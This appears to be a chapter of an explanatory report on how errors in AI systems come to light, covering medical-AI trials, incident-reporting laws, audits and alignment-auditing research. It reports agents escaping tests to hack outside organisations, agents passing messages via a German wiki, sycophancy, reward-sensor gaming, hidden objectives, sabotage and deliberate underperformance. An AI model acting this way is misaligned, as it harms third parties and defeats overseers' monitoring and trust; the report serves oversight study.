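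With 1,000 patients in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about two percentage points, so a difference of ten would be clear. However, patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. If each group consisted of ten hospitals with 100 patients each, and 2% of the variation in survival came from differences between hospitals, the typical chance difference would be almost four points. The trial would probably still detect a harm of ten points, but it could easily miss a harm of three.

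Comparing survival before and after deployment is cheaper, but other things may have changed too, such as the drugs in use or the kinds of patients. A staggered deployment avoids much of this problem. Hospitals adopt the system in a random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. This suits an organisation that cannot install the system everywhere at once but wants every hospital to have it eventually. The comparison ends when the last hospital adopts the system, so it cannot detect harm that begins later, for example after retraining. Keeping a few hospitals without the system would let the comparison continue.

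Any such comparison gives some patients worse care than others. If the system works, these are the patients in the comparison group, and if it is harmful, they are the patients whose doctors use it. People already confident that the system is safe may consider only the first possibility and refuse to withhold the system from anyone. Their refusal then prevents the test that could correct their belief, as with the hospital that never paid for an inspection.

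Not comparing can do more harm than comparing. Suppose the cancer centre randomly assigned 200 patients with fast-growing tumours, half to radiotherapy and half to none. Within six months, about 20 of the untreated patients would die who would have survived with radiotherapy. By then, the difference between 40% survival with treatment and 20% without it would usually be clear, and the centre could resume treating everyone. Without the comparison, another 20 patients would die for every 100 left untreated, for as long as the centre followed the model. A centre that had already stopped treatment could instead offer it to a random share of the patients the model excludes. This is a form of exploration, and here it would help the patients selected.

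Results from such trials can also improve the forecasts. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict each patient's outcome under a specified treatment. The cancer model would then show 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it, so the centre could see the benefit it was forgoing. Developers can train such models on ordinary records, but they must assume they have accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients.

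Balcarcel and colleagues acknowledge that randomised trials are often expensive and logistically complex, and sometimes unethical. Trials can take years, by which time the patients, the treatments or the model may have changed. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* that repeating the trial for each new version of a model is usually infeasible. They propose using an earlier trial to calculate upper and lower limits on a new version's effect. Their method assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that doctors rely more on a model that performs better for a given type of patient. Trial data can contradict these assumptions but cannot prove them.

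So far Zhang and colleagues have demonstrated the method only on partly simulated data. It also assumes that a prediction does not influence what it predicts. That is reasonable for software that detects pneumonia on an X-ray, because the software's output does not change whether the patient has pneumonia. It is false for the cancer model, because its survival forecasts affect who survives.

Researchers have tested several medical AI systems in randomised trials, and Zhang and colleagues cite examples from 2021 to 2025. Hospitals that keep monitoring an AI system against a comparison group in routine use are much harder to find. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had any plan for surveillance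 after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency called for monitoring, but mostly of predictive performance, the measure that improved in the cancer example.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) still treats monitoring patients' health outcomes as a long-term ideal. One obstacle is that organisations hold separate records and cannot easily combine them, so a hospital may know what its software predicted for a patient but never learn what happened after the patient went home.

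## What incident reporting has and has not corrected

A hospital cannot correct its beliefs about its software if it never learns what happened to its patients after they went home. Lawmakers have tried to fill some gaps in this kind of information by requiring companies to report serious failures to a public authority. By the end of 2026, the European Union and several US states had such laws for AI, but people had found most of the best-known errors in other ways.

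### Who must report, and how fast

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit and education, and those used as safety equipment in products such as lifts. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible for product safety. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident.

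The first report may be incomplete, but the provider then has to investigate. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could interfere with a later inquiry into the causes. Such a rule might have slowed AECL, which modified the Therac-25's switches before confirming that they had caused the overdose in Hamilton.

For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If a patient died after taking a dose recommended by a chatbot in this category, any duty to report the death would come from the separate rules for medical devices.

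Providers may not have to send reports under Article 73 yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems in products that other EU safety laws cover. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes this as a postponement of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and its original starting date was 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 may not apply to any system until those rules take effect.

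The guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* later listed the guidance among the documents the Commission still planned to develop in 2026.

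The duty for general-purpose models is already in force for those that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, in the Commission's view, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets fixed time limits for reporting.

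California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most advanced ones, to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act defines these incidents the same way and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026).

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases |
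| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
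| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New York State | 72 hours |

These reporting deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the incident, so a company has no deadline for reporting a failure it never notices.

### Harm that has already happened

The legal definition of an incident determines what regulators can learn from reports. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Yet the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first aim of reporting, so that authorities can identify harmful patterns and important risks.

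Reports of near misses would give an earlier warning. Suppose an unsafe chatbot causes serious harm once in 100,000 uses, and for each such case there are 99 others in which a pharmacist catches the error in time. In 10,000 uses there will be, on average, 0.1 cases of harm and 9.9 near misses. Even if every case of harm is reported, a regulator who hears only about harm has a 90% chance of hearing nothing, so the lack of reports would favour "safe" over "unsafe" by a factor of only 1.1. If every near miss is reported too, the chance of hearing nothing is about 1 in 22,000. With reports of harm alone, it would take a million uses to get evidence that strong.

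Industries with a long history of dangerous accidents routinely collect reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, and they describe a disagreement about whether the law should require one. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look trivial individually may be serious in total. But companies would have to write many more reports, and authorities would have to read them.

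Near misses are also easy to misread. A hospital whose pharmacist has caught 99 of a chatbot's 100 dosing errors might take this as proof that its safeguards work. The record is good evidence about the pharmacist, but it is also evidence that the chatbot often gets doses wrong, which will matter if the hospital later checks fewer answers to save money.

### Deception that raises the risk

California's definition of a critical safety incident goes slightly further than the EU's. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The deception must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe and must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

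An incident in July 2026 showed how narrow this category is. Agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There was no physical injury and little financial damage, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its conditions:

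1. The agents had to have deceived OpenAI. They got around its restrictions, but they may simply have used every means available without trying to hide anything.
2. The deception had to fall outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. It arguably did, because OpenAI was testing the models' skill at cyberattacks but had not planned for an attack on a real company.
3. The deception had to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, since the attack was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

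They concluded that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The same would be true in New York and Illinois, which use California's definition. Even when a report is mandatory, these laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

The third condition is also circular, because regulators need reports to find out whether an incident indicates a higher risk, but developers have to report an incident only if it already does. Arnold and Llerena would instead require developers to report the information most likely to change what governments and the public believe about risk, which could include unexpected events and security failures. In terms of Bayes' rule, developers would report observations whose likelihood ratio is far from 1, whether or not anyone was harmed.

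The proposal would have made the Hugging Face attack reportable. It would work less well if developers decided what counted as unexpected, because a developer confident in its system may blame a strange result on a faulty test and not report it.

### Does the law cover tests?

The attack came from an internal test, which also made its status under EU law uncertain. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required this but may not cover similar incidents in the future. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to a provision that exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and argues that the reporting duty for general-purpose models also depends on market access.

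Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation may settle whether the Act applies to AI systems that escape from tests. If the Act does not apply, a developer could learn months before release that its controls had failed, while regulators still believed they worked.

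The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident more broadly. Its definition also requires harm, but includes harm from developing an AI system. The OECD's public monitor, which summarises news reports automatically, classed the attack as an incident. Its summary, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), explains that a malfunction during testing had directly led to a cyberattack. So the same event was an incident for the OECD, was arguably not one for California, and was disputed in Europe.

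Existing definitions also work poorly when many AI systems interact. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident is a single event caused by a single system. In their example from Germany's fuel market, pricing programs reacted to each other and prices rose, although nobody had arranged it. Each seller could find no malfunction in its own program and honestly report no incident.

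### Reports that arrived and reports that did not

In the spring and summer of 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a dormant German wiki as a message board. OpenAI later sent the European Commission an incident report. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay".

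OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv also reports that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour during training, evaluation or deployment.

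Statements about individual cases do not show what share of failures are reported, and an official count of reports would not either without an estimate of how many failures went unreported.

Companies may also have a financial reason not to report. Under the AI Act, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion discovers a failure that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would delay a product and cost €30 million, while the fine for hiding it would be €300 million. If the company cared only about money, it would stay quiet unless it thought the chance of someone else finding out was above 10%. It would therefore hide the failures that outsiders were least likely to discover.

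This calculation leaves out reputation, honesty and the possibility that an employee will speak up. The AI Office has opened an anonymous reporting channel for engineers, contractors and others who work with providers. The public has fewer options, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The general complaints tool requires people to identify themselves and does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Someone who noticed strange agents on a website therefore could not use it to complain that the developer had failed to report them.

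### How five errors came to light

The table compares five cases in which people held a false belief about an AI system. The companies did not publish their beliefs as probabilities, so the second column is an inference from what they did and said.

| Case | False belief | What had seemed to support it | Who brought it to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 (public use) | The update made ChatGPT better | Good test results and approval from users in a trial | Users and OpenAI | About 2 days after full release |
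| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 (public use) | The taxis would stop for school buses; later, an update had fixed the fault | Low crash rates; the update itself | A school district, among others | About 3 months to a fix, which did not hold |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 (testing) | The test environment was isolated | OpenAI had set it up without internet access | Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days before OpenAI identified its agents |
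| Anthropic and three organisations, from April 2026 (testing) | The test environments were isolated | Anthropic had meant them to be | Anthropic | At least 3 months from the earliest case to disclosure |
| OpenAI and the German wiki, May to July 2026 | OpenAI's agents were not using other people's websites to exchange messages | The wiki was dormant, so few people would complain | Four outside researchers | Up to 4 months from the first activity to publication |

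OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had done well in its standard tests and that users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results, none of which specifically measured sycophancy.

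Approval in the trial was weak evidence that the update was good, because users were probably about as likely to approve of a more flattering model as of a more helpful one. Once everyone had the update, people complained publicly, and by 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day.

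Waymo struggled to fix failures that were easy to see. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that the company's driverless taxis illegally passed a stopped school bus in roughly the first three months of the 2025 school year. The district said five of these happened after Waymo told it about a software update. Waymo issued a recall in December, but the district continued to record violations, and the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

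Waymo's good crash record contained no sign of the problem, because a taxi that illegally passes a school bus without hitting a child has not crashed. The school district had its own evidence from cameras on its buses, and violations were frequent enough for it to test each fix quickly. Nineteen violations in three months is about 1.5 a week, so if an update had made no difference, the chance of two weeks without a violation would have been only about 5%. Waymo's belief that it had fixed the fault was therefore much easier to disprove than AECL's claim to have made a rare failure 100,000 times rarer.

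### From one company's logs to another's

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, according to International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident*, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI, whose test had gone wrong, did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

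The first accounts were incomplete. A week after OpenAI's announcement, the OECD's monitor reported that the agents had also broken into four other platforms (*OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, 2026). In early accounts, the agents had been after the answers to the test, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later concluded that they seemed mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

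METR's investigation was one of two by outside organisations. OpenAI published its own 38-page report on the same day, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). Together these documents contain far more than the brief summary SB 53 would have required, and they exist because OpenAI chose to publish its findings and work with outsiders.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A configuration fault had left test environments connected to the internet when they were supposed to be isolated.

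The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to check its old evaluations, but it doesn't prove this, since Anthropic could have found the problem in a routine review. A company that had never considered that its isolated tests might be reaching real organisations would have had little reason to look for this. After July 2026, every developer knew it was possible. A public report can therefore give other developers a hypothesis they had not considered, which Bayes' rule cannot do by itself. They can then test it against any records they have kept.

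Finding the configuration fault corrected the belief that the tests were isolated, but it did not show whether the models would respect limits that a working configuration did not enforce. A developer that only repaired the configuration could remain too confident about its models. Besides repairing the test environment, OpenAI paused some of its work for two weeks and introduced stricter monitoring, according to OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

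### Why some corrections were quick

In the two quickest corrections, the failure affected people who were paying attention and could see that something was wrong. ChatGPT's users read its answers every day, and Hugging Face had its own systems for detecting intruders. In both cases OpenAI could also act at once, because it had kept the earlier version of GPT-4o and controlled the agents running in its test.

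The German wiki had hardly any users who might have noticed the agents. They were active there from 11 May to 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Four outside researchers eventually examined the wiki and attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. The edits had been on the public internet, but nobody had had a reason to look at them.

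Legal deadlines seem to have played little part in finding these errors. They can make a company report what it knows sooner, but users, a school district, a victim and independent researchers brought four of the five errors to public attention. This fits the analysis of cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, in which people reported many of the incidents. The table probably exaggerates the role of outsiders, though, because errors that a developer's own monitors catch within minutes seldom make the news.

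### The errors missing from the table

The table includes only errors that somebody found, which makes discovery look faster and more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 false beliefs about AI systems arise at the start of a year. People discover 50 of them within a week, and each of the other 50 has a 2% chance of being discovered in any month. After six months, people will have discovered all of the first 50 and about six of the others. Someone who studied only those 56 known cases would conclude that people discover about 90% of false beliefs within a week. The true figure is 50%, and about 44 false beliefs would still be undiscovered.

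The delays in the table therefore cannot show how long a typical error lasts. The AI systems in the 2026 cases were too new for any error in them to have gone undiscovered for many years. Adding more cases of the same kind would not help, because they would also leave out errors that take years to discover.

Two independent lists of incidents would give some idea of how many are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many animals live in an area from two rounds of trapping. Suppose a developer finds 20 incidents in its logs and outside researchers find 10, of which 5 are also on the developer's list. The developer found half of the researchers' incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents, which implies a total of

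20 × 10 / 5 = 40

The two lists contain 25 different incidents, so about 15 remain undiscovered.

Both groups seem likely to find the same conspicuous incidents, which would make the estimate too low. The method also requires both groups to count incidents the same way, but Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures of one AI system are one incident or many. The activity on the German wiki could count as one incident, 3,103 incidents (one per agent) or 14,666 (one per edit). The estimate would also omit any incident that left no trace in the logs or in public, because neither group could list it.

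## What audits add to reporting

Incident reports and logs cover only situations that users have already created. An auditor can create new situations and watch what the AI system does. This lets the people who judge the system explore its behavior, which can be much quicker than waiting for a report.

### Random checks and targeted ones

Suppose that a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in a million ordinary uses. All of these failures concern patients with kidney disease who take two particular drugs together. One use in 200,000 involves such a patient, and the chatbot gets the dose wrong in 20% of those cases. An auditor who checked a million randomly chosen answers would find at least one failure with probability

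1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

An auditor who made up twenty questions about such patients would find one with probability

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

If neither auditor found a failure, the twenty questions would also be better evidence of safety. Twenty answers without a failure would be about 87 times as likely from a chatbot without this fault as from one with it, compared with 2.7 times for a million random checks without a failure.

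The auditor has to report the result for these patients separately, so that a million correct answers from ordinary use do not hide it. The sycophantic agent needed more than 20% honest answers to change its belief because it pooled its evidence. The audit questions also have to seem real, since a language model may behave differently when it detects a test.

The method works only if somebody suspects that this combination of drugs and disease is dangerous. Let c be the probability that the auditor's list of conditions to test includes the one that matters. However many questions the auditor asks about each condition on the list, an unsafe chatbot passes with a probability of at least 1 − c. A clean audit therefore cannot favour "safe" by more than

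1 / (1 − c)

If c is 50%, the limit is 2, which is less than the 2.7 from a million random checks. Random checks are slow, but they don't require knowing in advance what to look for.

A second auditor using the same list would not raise the limit, but one who independently drew up another list, with the same even chance of including the right condition, would raise it to 4. Auditors therefore have a reason not to start from the developer's own list of risks. The developer has probably already built safeguards against the dangers it thought of, so the system is least likely to fail in those conditions. An auditor who shared the belief that OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments were isolated would have had no reason to look for break-ins at other organisations.

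### Readings from somewhere else

Auditors also need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the hospital marks the chatbot's answers with software that makes the same mistake about the two drugs. The software marks every wrong answer as correct, so checking more answers only makes the hospital more confident in the chatbot.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for AI agents that learn from rewards. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The true reward for standing there is low, but the robot cannot discover this because it learns a state's reward only by being in that state, and here its only sensor is wrong.

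If the robot knows nothing about where its sensor might fail, it cannot learn the true rewards. For every account of the true rewards, there is an opposite account in which each reward r becomes 1 − r and the sensor's errors change so that the readings stay the same. The likelihood ratio between the two accounts is 1 whatever the robot does. For all the robot can tell, the shower could be valuable and baking cakes worthless. Over t steps, the robot's total true reward under one account plus its total under the other equals t, so the better it does under one, the worse it does under the other. Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

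An agent may do badly even if it knows that its reward sensor fails in only a few states. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which a Bayesian agent knows this, treats the sensor's readings only as evidence about the true reward, and tries to maximise that reward. With 100 states where the sensor might fail, the agent can lose an average of 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

The agent can do better if it can observe the reward of one state from another. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the sensor is wrong in at most one of them. If the agent can read only the reward of the state it is in, and reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, because either reading might be wrong. Suppose instead that the agent can read both rewards from each state, and gets 0 and 1 both times. Any other pair of true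 rewards would require the sensor to be wrong in both states, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

More generally, let q be the largest number of states in which the sensor could be wrong. The agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state where it knows the sensor works, or from more than 2q states, since most of the readings must then be correct. This assumes that errors depend on the state the agent observes from, and that the agent can reach all of these states.

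For the hospital, a pharmacist who calculates each dose independently would be a second source, and records from clinics that later treat the patients would be a third. If at most one of the three is wrong about a dose, the majority is right. With only two sources, a disagreement would show that there was an error but not which source was wrong. If all three relied on the same faulty drug database, they could all agree on the wrong dose.

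Developers can give one another a second source of evidence about their models. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house evaluations on each other's public models, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, which OpenAI had not specifically measured before it released the flattering GPT-4o update that April. But two companies that build similar products may overlook some of the same dangers.

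### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with good instruments may still have reasons to misreport what they show. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published as *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required heavily polluting industrial plants to submit an audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

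All 473 eligible plants in two regions took part. For a random half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees.
3. They had independent engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their reports matched the colleges' measurements.

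Near the end of the experiment, the colleges measured pollution at some of the plants still under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. About 29% of the readings in those plants' audits falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

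The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

These results show that a favourable report was weak evidence of compliance under the old system. A true reading above the limit had about a 65% chance of being reported as compliant, so a favourable report multiplied the odds of compliance by only 1.5. Under the new system that chance was about 14%, and a favourable report multiplied the odds by 7. Both multipliers assume that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

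Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The threat was real, since the regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

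The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. When they began paying for accuracy, the pollution auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests that this payment had its own effect.

Smoke is easier to audit than an AI system because two teams can measure the same chimney in the same way and compare the result with a legal limit. Teams auditing a language model could reach different conclusions in good faith, but a second team could at least repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model.

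### Looking for a fault that somebody has hidden

Auditors who want to find a fault and are free to report it may still miss it. To measure how often this happens, researchers train a language model to have a hidden fault, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues did this with a model that had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored and that they had also trained to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams discovered the objective. *AuditBench* also cites a study in which auditors who could only prompt the models and read their answers failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

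Human audits of this kind are hard to repeat because a team can't redo one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent do the auditing. They created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

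The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only converse with the model. Its most effective additional tool, which used another language model to write varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internal workings helped with some models but were less effective overall. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest.

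In one case, the agent mainly struggled to think of the right condition to test. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never claimed to work there would notice nothing odd. The agent rarely found the behaviour through conversation. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who claimed to be from Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

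Suggestions can also lead an auditor away from a fault. In some investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent could read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program that follows written instructions about what to explore. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes using 111 such instructions to test 14 leading models. In 41 of 64 investigations with the summaries, the agent found that the model deferred to users who were wrong, compared with 17 without them. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. After reading the summaries, it questioned the models about a third as often, and in half of those investigations it used its questions to test ideas from Petri.

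The agent sometimes had the evidence but did not see what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool showed the agent that the model's internal activity was related to the format of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis about a model's behaviour but hard to think of the right one.

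Other tests have had better results. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, five models are also too few to rule out a detection rate as low as 37% or a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

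Real faults could be harder to find than implanted ones, since narrow training tends to leave clear traces in a model. Sheshadri and colleagues also used a fairly small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their auditor, and a stronger one might do better. Their figures still give some idea of how much a clean audit should reassure people. If audits caught 58% of hidden faults and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would multiply the odds that a model is safe by 2.4. If they caught 22%, it would multiply them by 1.3.

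### The arrangements of 2026

In 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring audits of the largest AI developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outside evaluators voluntarily. The table compares these arrangements with the Gujarat experiment.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Access | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund | Measurements at the plant | The regulator could fine or close the plant |
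| Illinois SB 315 | The developer hires the auditor | All necessary materials | A published report with redactions; a fine if the developer broke the law |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic chose METR | Close to an employee's | METR can publish it |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Anthropic chose Faculty and pays it | Unsettled when Anthropic announced it | Unsettled when Anthropic announced it |
| OpenAI and four evaluators | OpenAI chose the evaluators | Some of the resources that its researchers use | The evaluators can publish it, with redactions |
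| White House accord | Each company decides | No agreed standard | Nothing binding |

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply (WSGR Data Advisor). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

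A ban on financial interests does not stop auditors from wanting to be hired again next year. The old system in Gujarat, an example of what policy researchers call the "auditee pays" model, had the same weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) discusses the model's risks and alternatives in an appendix. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would have the federal government license and oversee auditors, but according to DLA Piper (2026), developers would still hire them. Gujarat's regulator also certified auditors, and that did not stop the false reports.

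The Illinois audit checks whether a developer meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, the document that sets out how the developer manages catastrophic risks. Cooley (2026) describes this as progress from documenting a process to proving that it works. However, a developer could follow its framework faithfully and still have a dangerous model if the framework did not anticipate the danger. An auditor who looked only at compliance would then miss the danger too.

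Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company they assess. Anthropic's first was Faculty, a firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funds.

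In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The researchers have the highest of three levels of access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

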